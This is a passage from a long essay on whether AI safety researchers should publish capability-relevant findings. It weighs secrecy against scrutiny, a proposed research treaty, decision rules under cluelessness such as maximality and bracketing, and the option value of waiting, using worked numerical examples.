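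Leake also argues that alignment needs more serial time, for work in which each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers can't make up for lost days. This makes the 91 extra days more valuable. But if researchers can't read about the previous step, they will also take longer to complete the next one.

The calculation is about a policy for all safety research, so it can't determine whether to publish a particular paper. A safety result with an obvious use in training larger models might be worth withholding even if safety researchers should publish most of their work. The calculation also doesn't support publishing a pure capability finding, since safety researchers may do almost as well without it.

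Another researcher who replied to Leake thought people often overestimate how dangerous their ideas are. Good ideas about capabilities are hard to find, and most ideas fail when someone tests them. A safety researcher who is too frightened to investigate an idea or discuss it with people who know the field may keep believing it is a breakthrough. Secrecy can therefore make estimates of s less accurate, and an overestimate then seems to justify more secrecy.

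### Less scrutiny and other channels

Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) compares AI with cryptography, where researchers share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. AI models have weaknesses too, such as vulnerability to attackers who corrupt the training data, and many may go unnoticed if outsiders can't see how the systems work. A secret safety method may also have a hidden flaw, and a lab that relies on it may feel safe enough to go faster than it should.

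Secrecy can also make warnings less persuasive. A team that has found evidence of danger can't expect other labs or governments to act on it if they aren't allowed to see it.

If conferences and journals refused risky papers, some of the research would appear elsewhere. AI researchers routinely post papers online before review, so a rejection may come after the finding is public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns about lax journals that charge authors, which new researchers are especially likely to use. Strict conferences might push risky work into these journals, where the developers who want it could still read it but no competent reviewer would have suggested leaving out the dangerous details. Reviewers would do better to offer authors a way to publish part of the work than to reject it outright.

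In a forum discussion of secrecy rules for alignment research, one participant suggested posting borderline results online under a pseudonym, without publicity. Another pointed out that software that compares writing styles might later identify the author, and that the discovery would draw attention to the paper.

Trying to suppress a finding can suggest to others that it is real. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together largely from public sources. Because the department rarely commented on secrets that had already come out, its lawsuit led people to think he was at least partly right. An AI lab that announces it is withholding a breakthrough may similarly alert its rivals that there is something to find.

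### A ban on the research itself

A lab that withholds a finding can still use it, and other labs can still look for it. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would address both problems by banning dangerous research, whether or not it is published.

A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training any new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to find out whether anyone was breaking the research rules.

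The team in the worked example would probably not be allowed to develop its method, let alone publish it, because cheaper ways to find better model designs would undermine a limit on computing.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and end America's lead. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and inspections might leak sensitive information. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is bad enough to justify all this.

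They don't claim that one country could achieve the same alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also say the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet, so a team that withholds its finding has to assume other labs will keep looking for it.

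## Treating the question as unanswerable

A researcher may study the arguments carefully and still find no probability she could defend that faster AI progress is good. She could publish or withhold by default, or she could accept that she has no answer and look for a way to decide without one.

Philosophers call a researcher clueless when she can't say whether publishing or withholding a paper has the better expected consequences overall. They disagree about how common cluelessness is and what a clueless person should do.

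### Simple and complex cluelessness

Almost any act has large effects that nobody can foresee. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The help delays both people slightly, which changes whom they run into and, before long, which children other people conceive. Everything those children do is partly a result of the help. Such effects don't fade with time, and they are very unlikely to balance out exactly. If each effect is like a random step left or right, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the number of steps.

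Still, this is no reason to hesitate to help the lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. We should give both stories the same probability, so they add nothing to the expected difference between helping and not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

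Her reasoning uses a principle of indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. As a general rule, it leads to contradictions. For someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are a list of ten colours. Greaves concludes that only restricted versions of the principle can be true, but that everyone relies on some version, for example when tossing an unfamiliar coin. A restricted version covers the stories about the old lady because they match so exactly.

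Complex cluelessness is different. Greaves gives three conditions for it:

- There is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
- There is also some reason to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments draw on different facts, so they don't match the way the stories about the old lady do. She thinks no plausible principle requires even odds whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

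Publishing a paper has both kinds of effect. Someone who stops to read the abstract may miss a train and meet a future spouse on the next one. The team can ignore this possibility because withholding the paper could just as easily lead to a marriage. Acceleration, by contrast, meets the first two conditions for complex cluelessness. The arguments for and against faster AI rest on different evidence, and swapping "publish" and "withhold" doesn't turn one argument into the other.

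Whether acceleration meets the third condition depends on the paper and on how closely a person can estimate things like the risk from advanced AI. If the paper sped up progress by only two days, the team would publish whether faster progress was good or bad, so it would not be clueless about what to do.

Greaves notes that the three conditions also fit decisions about going to war, choosing a degree course or giving up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without much distress. She suggests that either the distress people feel about charity is excessive, or the conditions don't explain it. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't make a team's decision about whether to publish unusual.

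### Deciding with a range of probabilities

One way to describe a clueless person's beliefs is with an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the forum question session *AMA* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests setting credences much as someone who wants a single number would, but keeping all the candidate numbers when choosing between them seems arbitrary. Suppose the team does this and can't narrow p, the probability that acceleration is good, any further than 0.2 to 0.8.

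Publishing is worth 18p − 6, so its expected value ranges from −2.4 when p is 0.2 to 8.4 when p is 0.8. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the maximality rule is a plausible candidate for choosing when the expected value is a range. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value for every probability in the set. Withholding is better when p is 0.2 and publishing is better when p is 0.8, so the rule permits both.

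That doesn't make the two options equally good. If they were equal, any small improvement to the paper would make publishing the better option. Suppose the team adds a tutorial that raises the direct benefit from 4 to 5. The range becomes −1.4 to 9.4, and maximality still permits both options. For publishing to be better at every probability, the direct benefit would have to exceed 6.4 or, with the benefit at its original 4, the speed-up would have to be under 6.25 days.

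Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any probability assignment in the set. In the example, this rule would permit neither publishing nor withholding. She finds a third approach more promising, in which it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. She objects that maximality makes the clueless person's situation look like a choice between two identical bales of hay, which isn't how it feels.

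Mogensen acknowledges another drawback, which appears when there are more than two options. Suppose the team could also publish a paper without the details. The table gives two versions of that paper, again with invented numbers.

| Option | Direct benefit | Speed-up | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 4 | 10 days | −2.4 | 8.4 |
| Paper without details, of little use | 1 | 4 days | −1.6 | 2.8 |
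| Paper without details, still useful | 3 | 4 days | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 days | 0 | 0 |

If the paper without details would be of little use, publishing it is never the best option, because withholding is best when p is below one third and publishing the full paper is best when p is above one third. Maximality still permits publishing the paper without details, because doing so is better than publishing the full paper when p is 0.2 and better than withholding when p is 0.8.

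Elliott Thornley built an argument on this flaw, and *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it won first prize in an August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's work on cluelessness. In the example, the team could draw lots, with a 40% chance of publishing in full and a 60% chance of withholding. The lottery is worth 7.2p − 2.4 and the weak paper 7.2p − 3, so the lottery is better by 0.6 whatever p is. Even someone with no idea of p can therefore rule out some options, and Thornley recommends choosing an option that is best on at least one probability in the set. One judge, whose comments appear in *Results*, liked the argument but thought that being best on at least one probability was very thin support for an option, since it might be terrible on the others.

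The third row of the table is more useful to a real team. It shows that publishing a paper without details, which keeps most of the direct benefit, is better than withholding the work entirely at every value of p from 0.2 to 0.8, so maximality no longer permits withholding it entirely. The team may make more progress by looking for a version like this than by continuing to argue about p.

### What "permitted" leaves open

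With only the original two options, the clueless team has no reason based on overall consequences to publish or to withhold. People who say "nobody knows whether faster AI is good, so we should publish" are assuming that openness should be the default, and people who conclude the opposite are assuming the same about caution. Either assumption may be defensible, but it needs a justification other than cluelessness.

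A team that is clueless about the total consequences of publishing can still have other reasons to publish or not. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, stresses that such cluelessness doesn't undermine rules such as avoiding dishonesty, or virtues such as compassion. The team may have promised its funders a public result, or signed a contract that forbids one. A junior member may need the paper to get a job. A promise to a funder would normally look trivial beside the arrival of superintelligence, but if the team can't tell whether the larger effects are good or bad, it can reasonably let the promise decide.

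Giving such a reason can also be more honest. DiGiovanni thinks people who admit they are acting without an answer will be more open to a better approach when one appears. Outsiders can check a company's claim that it withheld a finding because the contract required it, whereas a company that says it did so for the good of humanity is claiming knowledge that a clueless person doesn't have.

### Bracketing

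Many people feel that if they can't judge some of an act's effects, they should decide based on the others. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this thought into a rule and illustrates it with a choice, borrowed from Mogensen, between donating to a malaria charity and to one that grants wishes to critically ill children.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future generations |
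|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 if resources run out, 50 if not |
| Wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 if resources run out, 50 if not |

The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the money goes to the wish charity. If it goes to the malaria charity, the population may grow, and the probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The wish charity is then worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. The malaria charity is worth between −60 and 15. Neither charity is better at every probability in that range, so maximality permits both. But if the donor sets future generations aside, the malaria charity is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1.

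Kollin and colleagues describe two ways of deciding what to set aside. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each beneficiary separately, sets aside anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups for which she can compare the options' overall effects, and chooses the option that is better for those groups. If different options are better for different groups, this method does not rank the options.

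Both methods favour the malaria charity, but they can give different answers in other cases. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on something nobody can predict. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol gets nothing under A. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set aside Bob and Carol, because it is unclear which option is better for either of them, and choose A for Ann's sake. But B always produces a total of 20, and A only 11. Under top-down bracketing, we choose B, because it is clearly better for the group as a whole. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

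One of the essays that shared second prize in the competition defends the bottom-up method. Its pseudonymous author argues that the reasons to help people come from individuals. Ann has a clear complaint against B, while neither Bob nor Carol has a clear complaint against either option, so a total benefit that no one person receives shouldn't override Ann's complaint. One judge moved towards the bottom-up method after reading this. Still, a rule that gives up 9 units of benefit for certain is hard to accept.

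### Rankings that go round in a circle

Both kinds of bracketing can rank options in a circle. The example below uses numbers from Kollin and colleagues but replaces their abstract options with ways of releasing a finding. Nobody has any idea how likely each case is.

| | Today's users | Later generations, case 1 | Later generations, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Paper without details | 1 | 20 | 2 |
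| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The team can't tell whether the full paper or the paper without details is better for later generations, so it sets those generations aside and picks the full paper because it is better for today's users. By the same reasoning, it prefers the paper without details to publishing nothing. But in both cases, publishing nothing is better for later generations than the full paper, and they gain more than today's users lose, so the team prefers publishing nothing to the full paper.

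A team with such preferences could end up worse off for no reason. Suppose it has the full paper ready and can release a slightly worse version of it now. If it refuses, it will get a chance to switch to the paper without details, and then a chance to switch to publishing nothing. The team foresees that it would end up with the paper without details, and it prefers even the slightly worse full paper to that. So it releases the worse version, although it could have released the original.

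Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can guide a choice without being a claim about which outcome is better. If all three options are available at once, they use a rule for circular rankings that permits any of them. For a series of choices, they have the team compare whole plans before bracketing. The team first discards every plan with a step that is worse, on every probability, than something else it could still do. That removes the slightly worse paper. The reply works for this problem, but Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that their rule for a series of choices is the best one. They suspect that it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information when that is obviously sensible.

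### Bracketing the decision to publish

In the worked example, the direct benefit of 4 goes to safety researchers and users. If acceleration mainly affects other people, and the team can't tell whether it helps or harms them, the team sets those people aside. Only the direct benefit remains, so both kinds of bracketing favour publishing.

A team that publishes by default would also publish here, but bracketing doesn't require the team to believe that the good and harm from acceleration cancel out. The two rules also differ when the evidence improves. If the team narrows its range for p to between 0.1 and 0.3, publishing is worth between −4.2 and −0.6. Acceleration is now clearly bad in expectation, so the team has no grounds for setting it aside. It withholds the paper, while a team that publishes by default would still publish.

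With p anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, however, the size of the speed-up doesn't change the result of bracketing. If it were 100 days, publishing would be worth between −60 and 48, and bracketing would still favour it because of the benefit of 4. Someone may reasonably think it reckless to let such a small benefit decide when so much is at stake. A defender of bracketing can answer that withholding might mean forgoing 48, and that the team has already admitted it can't weigh that possible gain against the possible loss of 60.

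### When advanced AI is near

Bracketing gives a clear answer in the example because the two kinds of effect seem to fall on different people. But if advanced AI is only a few years away, most of the people the paper helps directly will be alive when it arrives, and acceleration may affect whether they survive.

Suppose, as in Bostrom's model, that a successful launch of superintelligence lets people live for about 1,400 more years, and that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year. Launching ten days sooner then shortens the average living person's life expectancy by roughly half a year if the risk at launch is 20%, but adds about a month if the risk is 5%. A user of the team's method probably gains much less than either amount from the paper. If the team finds both risk estimates reasonable, it can't say whether publishing is good for that user overall.

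Bottom-up bracketing therefore excludes her and every other direct beneficiary in her position. If everyone is like her, nobody is left whose interests favour publishing, and the team still can't tell whether to publish.

Taking account of the differences between people doesn't restore a clear answer. In Bostrom's model, a healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence would give everyone, so she gains nothing from its coming ten days sooner and loses ten days of safety work. Withholding the research is therefore better for her chances of survival. A patient with weeks to live has little to lose from a catastrophe and much to gain from an early cure. Bottom-up bracketing counts both kinds of people, and how their interests balance depends on the disputed risk.

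Kollin and colleagues mention one way to reach a decision, which is to treat short episodes in a life as the beneficiaries instead of whole people. A user's next few months go better if the team publishes, whatever happens to her later. The team can count that benefit, set aside her later years and publish. But its choice to count episodes instead of people would then have decided the matter, and she might well object that she cares more about surviving the decade than about having better software this spring.

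One of the competition's judges thinks short episodes are the more plausible unit, but still doubts that people can use the best-motivated versions of bracketing to decide what to do. The judge points out that a donation for bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is unclear whether the good outweighs the bad. The same is true of a paper that accelerates AI. Bracketing is most persuasive when advanced AI is far enough away that few of the people who benefit directly will live to see it.

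### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far, the team has known what the good and bad cases are and has been unsure only of their probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks the problem is worse, because people have thought of many of the possible consequences only vaguely or not at all. He calls this unawareness.

He argues that to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate the first act higher. They have no such reason if they understand the consequences too crudely. He thinks this is true for any pair of acts, since the consequences may include what happens after superintelligence and the settlement of space. He concludes that impartial concern for total consequences never justifies preferring one act to another.

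Suppose a confident team puts p at exactly 0.8, so that publishing is worth 8.4. The team then gives a 10% probability to some case it hasn't thought of, in which a day of acceleration could be worth anything from −10 to +10. The known cases, now 90% likely, are worth 4 + 0.9 × 4.4, or about 8. The unknown case adds between −10 and +10. Publishing is now worth between −2 and 18, so the team, which had a clear answer before, is now clueless about whether to publish.

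Unknown considerations would have an expected effect of zero if they were as likely to favour publishing as withholding, but DiGiovanni gives two reasons to doubt that they are. First, discovering a new consideration should change someone's view of those they haven't discovered. Second, people may be more likely to notice ideas they find interesting, so the known considerations may not be a fair sample. These are good reasons to doubt a perfect balance, but it is less clear that they justify a range as wide as −10 to +10. A team that allowed only −5 to +5 would still publish.

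DiGiovanni also points to a history of discoveries that reversed people's views about how to do good. In *AMA*, Ben West asked him for the clearest example. They discussed early warnings about the dangers of AI, which people gave in good faith but which may have attracted others to the technology. West replied that people already knew about this risk and misjudged it, since Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011. DiGiovanni thinks they knew about it only in general terms and missed the specific ways it could happen.

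The debate about publication fits West's account better. In 2017, Bostrom listed the main long-term effects of faster AI, and people still argue about the same ones. Mostly, they have changed their views of how large and how close those effects are. But this is only nine years of evidence, and DiGiovanni's argument covers the whole future.

Richard Ngo and others object that people also make ordinary decisions with incomplete knowledge. DiGiovanni replies that understanding becomes too crude when arbitrary choices about the missing details would change the answer. Such choices rarely change the answer to an everyday question, where people know how things work and have a record of success. Jim Buhler responds in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) that it is unclear when understanding becomes too crude. For a paper, the extremes are fairly clear. Other labs' use of a method over the next year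 is an ordinary forecasting problem, while the value of a ten-day speed-up to people thousands of years from now is not. The question for a team that cares mainly about people now alive is somewhere in between, and the team has more hope of answering it than DiGiovanni's conclusion suggests.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes not having reached a conclusion from the much stronger claim that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate. Many people who say they are clueless about acceleration have probably spent an afternoon on it. They just haven't reached a conclusion yet, and their range for p may narrow once they work through the estimates of risk and safety progress.

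In his essay, which shared second prize, Magnus Vinding objects to maximality itself. If 99 probabilities in the set favour publishing and one doesn't, the rule treats the question as completely open. He would measure the degree of support instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the worked example, publishing has a midpoint of 3 and a half-width of 5.4, and withholding is fixed at zero, so publishing scores 3/5.4, or 0.56. A score above 1 would mean publishing was better on every probability.

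This handles a single outlier more sensibly, but the result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the team moved its range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.1–0.5, the score would turn negative. One judge objected that nobody can locate the ends precisely enough. In this example, the formula also leads to the same choice as using the middle of the range as one's probability, which a clueless person has already declined to do.

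The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award the largest prize. But one judge was DiGiovanni, and the other two, Mogensen and Clifton, have both written papers that take cluelessness seriously, so their verdict isn't strong evidence that the argument is sound.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) claims that people lose nothing by assuming that the argument is wrong, because if it is right, there is no good reason to choose one act over another. DiGiovanni had already answered that people have other reasons for acting, which may conflict with their best guess about total consequences. For example, a researcher who promised her colleagues confidentiality loses something if she breaks that promise because of an unfounded guess about the far future.

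### Having to bet anyway

Someone who thinks rational people always have precise probabilities can say that the team's choice is a bet whether or not it publishes. If it publishes, it is acting as though p were at least one third, so it might as well state its estimate of p and let others criticise it.

In the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Halstead (2019) argued that credences should always be sharp. He added that similar arguments for cluelessness apply to his own self-interest, but that he still wasn't going to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Greaves grants that a view like this may be correct. On that view, each person settles on a probability by whatever means, lets consequences guide their actions as usual, and has no rational basis for feeling uneasy.

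DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't supply a reason for either choice. If someone has to name the capital of a country she has never heard of, she will say something, but her answer provides no information about the country. He also rejects the claim that people with precise probabilities make better decisions, because he thinks the standard for "better" already assumes such probabilities.

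Precise probabilities have the clear advantage of keeping a series of decisions consistent. Suppose the team has two papers, each with a speed-up of ten days. The first has a direct benefit of 4 and the second has one of 2. With p anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, maximality permits either choice for each paper, so the team might withhold the first and publish the second. It would then be 2 worse off, whatever the value of p, than if it had published the first and withheld the second. A team that used one value of p for both papers would not do this, because any value that justifies publishing the second also justifies publishing the first.

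Philosophers often use cases like this, known as money pumps, to argue that every pair of options must be comparable. DiGiovanni replies that this argument depends on the assumption that people should ignore their past choices at each step, which he finds much less plausible than his own premises. Kollin and colleagues have the team compare complete plans, and publishing only the second paper is a worse plan than publishing only the first. A clueless team can therefore avoid the mistake, but only by keeping a record of what it has withheld and checking it before each new decision. An institution whose members decide case by case, with nobody looking at the whole series, would do better to agree on a number.

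Stating a probability may affect a single decision less than either side suggests. A careful researcher who puts the probability that faster AI progress is good at 0.5 publishes, while a colleague who has read the same arguments and puts it at 0.25 withholds. If neither can give the other a reason to change their estimate, an outsider would learn little from watching them about whether faster progress is good.

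### Simulated agents

*The Learning Trap* (2026), another entry in the competition, tested these approaches with simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the person who submitted it reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, agents could try any of ten projects whose true values they didn't know, or choose a safe option worth nothing. They had 500 turns and saw noisy results from whatever they tried. One agent used precise probabilities. Two others shared the same range of probabilities. One of these two picked at random among the options that maximality permits, and the other took the safe option unless a project was better on every probability in the range. Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the random picker about 670, not a significant difference. The cautious agent earned nothing because it never tried a project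 and so never learned anything.

In the second simulation, agents chose once between two acts and never saw the consequences. Agents that acted on their best guess did no better than agents that tossed a coin.

In the third, an agent could enter an unfamiliar field once, find out whether it was good or harmful, and then stay or go back. If the field was good, each turn there was worth twice as much as a turn at home. If it was harmful, the agent lost the equivalent of 50 turns at home, once. With only ten turns, exploring was worthwhile if the chance of a good field was above 84%. With 500 turns, a 9% chance was enough, so an agent that considered any chance from 15% to 90% reasonable would explore under maximality alone.

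DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as the default. He also said that an agent needs to learn about all the considerations that could reverse the answer, not just some new ones. He added that nobody knows how many turns humanity has.

A publication decision most closely resembles the second simulation. A team that publishes will see who uses its method and can improve its next estimate of the speed-up, but it will almost certainly never see whether ten days of acceleration made the world better or worse. Unlike the agent in the third simulation, it also can't go back, because other labs will keep the method. Publishing to find out whether acceleration is good therefore makes little sense, though a team that waits may learn enough from other sources to narrow its range.

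## Waiting and keeping the choice open

A team can usually publish a paper later but can't take it back once it's out, so waiting has value if the team expects to learn in the meantime whether faster AI progress is good.

Even a team that cares only about average outcomes can gain by waiting if it has good reason to expect new information. The argument for waiting therefore doesn't assume that harm counts for more than benefit, or that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to publish.

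### Forests and wild corn

Economists developed this argument to analyze decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) each present a version of it. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain future benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

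*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a simpler version with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now, later or never, and development is permanent. By the start of the second period, the planner will know how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth wild, but can use this knowledge to choose the better option only if the land is still wild.

Someone who waits for the news can then choose the best option given what they learn. Their average outcome is at least as good as the average from the best choice made beforehand, and often better. The difference between these averages is the option value of leaving the land alone for now.

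Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year, so breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop. In their partly hypothetical calculation, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.111 billion, and preserving it only $0.763 billion. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would develop now for any immediate gain. But the option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate gain exceeds that.

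For a research team, publishing a finding corresponds to developing wild land. The argument carries over if publishing is irreversible and the team learns something by waiting that it could learn without publishing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime, so a team that will be just as uncertain next year gains nothing by waiting.

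Fisher and Hanemann prove their result only for a choice between full development and none. It therefore applies better to deciding between publishing a full paper and publishing nothing than to deciding how much to publish.

### Waiting in the worked example

Suppose the team can wait a few months before deciding. Late publication is worth 1 less than publication now, because safety researchers and users go without the method in the meantime. With probability q, the team learns during the wait whether acceleration is good or bad. It withholds the paper if it learns that acceleration is bad, and otherwise publishes.

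| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 12 | −6 |
| Wait and learn the sign | 11 (publish) | 0 (withhold) |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 11 | −7 |

If the good and bad cases are equally likely, publishing now is worth 3. Waiting is worth 5.5 if the news comes and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected value is:

**5.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3.5q**

This is more than 3 when q is above 2/7, or about 29%. The 3.5q term is the option value. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. Here deferring loses 1 unit of value, and the information is worth 3.5q.

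A team that can't narrow p any further than 0.2 to 0.8 has to repeat the calculation across that range.

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −2.4 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, q = 0.2 | −2.3 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Wait, q = 0.5 | −0.6 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Wait, q = 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 8.5 |

Waiting is better than both publishing now and never publishing across the whole range of p only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Waiting is hardest to justify at p = 0.8, because someone who is already fairly sure that faster progress is good expects the news to confirm it and so sees little reason to delay.

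Maximality permits an option unless some alternative beats it at every reasonable probability. Under this rule, the team could publish now or never publish. If q is above 5/7, however, the rule excludes both options and the team has to wait. If the wait then ends without news, publishing is worth anything from −3.4 to 7.4, and maximality again permits the team to publish or never publish. So waiting can settle a choice that maximality leaves open, but only if the team is likely to learn a lot soon.

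Ruling out permanent secrecy requires much less. Waiting and publishing only if the news is good is worth 11pq, which is above zero at every p in the range, however small q is. If keeping the finding on file has no downside, the team has no reason to decide now never to publish.

### What could reveal the sign, and when

It is easy to overestimate q, because plenty of relevant news will move p a little without revealing the sign.

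Suppose the team puts p at 0.5 and will certainly get evidence that moves p to either 0.6 or 0.4. The team would publish in both cases, so the evidence is worth nothing to it. If the evidence moves p to 0.7 or 0.3 instead, the team publishes after good news and withholds after bad news. That plan is worth 2.8 on average, less than the 3 from publishing now. Waiting is better than publishing now only if the evidence will move p to at least about 0.72 or at most about 0.28.

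The example used Christiano's formula with c at 0.9 in the good case and 0 in the bad case. For each day gained now, c is the fraction the world gets back later, and it depends largely on how much labs already invest in similar work. The team could probably learn something about this within weeks by asking people at several labs how they test design changes. A rough answer might be enough, because if r stays at 2, publishing is worth more than zero when c is above 0.3.

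The team should also get evidence fairly soon about whether developers will slow down at the right moment. In Bostrom's two-stage model, hurrying towards AGI can make sense if developers then pause before deploying it. Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, and the team can watch whether rivals do anything similar and whether governments adopt rules like Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Still, a voluntary delay of one training run is weak evidence about what companies would do with a much more valuable system.

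The risk from advanced AI is harder to learn about in time. If current fixes for reward hacks kept working longer than Christiano expects, that would be a reason to lower the estimate of risk. But each model's behavior is imperfect evidence of how the next will behave, and the best evidence about very capable systems will come from studying them. By then, the ten days in the example will already have been gained or lost.

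The team won't learn how much weight to give future generations just by waiting, though it might use the time to think about the question or consult other people.

### When others find it first

The calculation so far assumes that no other lab gets the method while the team waits. In the example, though, other labs get it after 250 days on average, through rediscovery or a leak. The longer the team waits, the more likely it is that other labs already have the method, which leaves the team less to decide.

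A 60-day wait leaves 190 of the original 250 days. If the direct benefit and the speed-up both shrink in proportion to the time remaining, publishing then has 76% of its original value, or 9.1 in the good case and −4.6 in the bad one. The table uses this gradual loss instead of the fixed loss of 1.

| Length of wait | Late publication, good case | Late publication, bad case | q needed if p = 0.5 | q needed for every p from 0.2 to 0.8 |
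|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 11.0 | −5.5 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 60 days | 9.1 | −4.6 | 0.32 | not possible |
| 125 days | 6 | −3 | not possible | not possible |

A short wait looks better than before because it also reduces the harm if the team later publishes by mistake, but a long wait looks much worse. If the team waits 125 days, halfway to the average date, even learning for certain whether faster progress is good or bad only makes waiting as good as publishing now. For a team whose range extends to p = 0.8, the limit on waiting is about a month.

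These limits depend on the estimate of how soon others would rediscover the finding. If rediscovery would take 1,250 days instead of 250, each wait in the table could be five times as long.

Leaks can end the option much sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The company first let people use the model on its own servers and planned to release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, later. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

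### Lost time and endless delay

Researchers can't take back a published paper or recover the time they lose by waiting to publish. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that an investment's costs can be as irreversible as the loss of a benefit.

Fisher and Hanemann's model allows for this, since the planner weighs the option value against what developing the land would earn in the first period. The objection is therefore a reason to estimate honestly how much would be lost by waiting. At p = 0.5, if the loss is 2 instead of 1, the team needs a q above 1/2 to justify waiting. If the loss is 3, q must be above 2/3.

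Repeated short waits can also turn into permanent secrecy without anyone choosing it. Suppose every wait costs another 1 and p stays at 0.5. After one wait with no news, publishing is worth 2, and a second wait is worthwhile if q is above 1/4. The threshold for the first wait was higher, at 2/7, because publishing was worth more then. After three waits with no news, publishing is worth nothing on average, so the team does no better by publishing than by keeping the paper secret.

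A team that expected news and didn't get it should usually lower its estimate of q, which makes another wait harder to justify. It also helps to decide in advance what happens on a certain date if nothing has changed. Under MIRI's policy, research stayed secret if nobody acted. A team that only means to wait could instead agree to publish unless someone objects by that date.

### When publishing brings the news

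Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns doesn't depend on developing the land, and they call this assumption very important. In their example, the knowledge comes from research on the wild plant, not from building on its habitat.

This assumption may fit research findings less well. Safety researchers might be able to adapt the team's method to predict which dangerous behaviours will appear in a large model. If so, withholding the method would slow the research that could show whether faster progress is good.

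That is a benefit of publishing, and it belongs in B. But information that comes from publishing arrives too late to inform the decision to publish, and can only improve later decisions, including other people's. The team might learn much of the same by sharing the method privately with a few safety researchers, and it could still decide whether to publish after they reported back.

### News that makes the choice harder

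I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with precise probabilities never lowers her expected value by looking at free evidence before she decides. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain why the theorem fails for people whose probabilities are imprecise.

In one example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1, and anyone who cares about expected value should take it.

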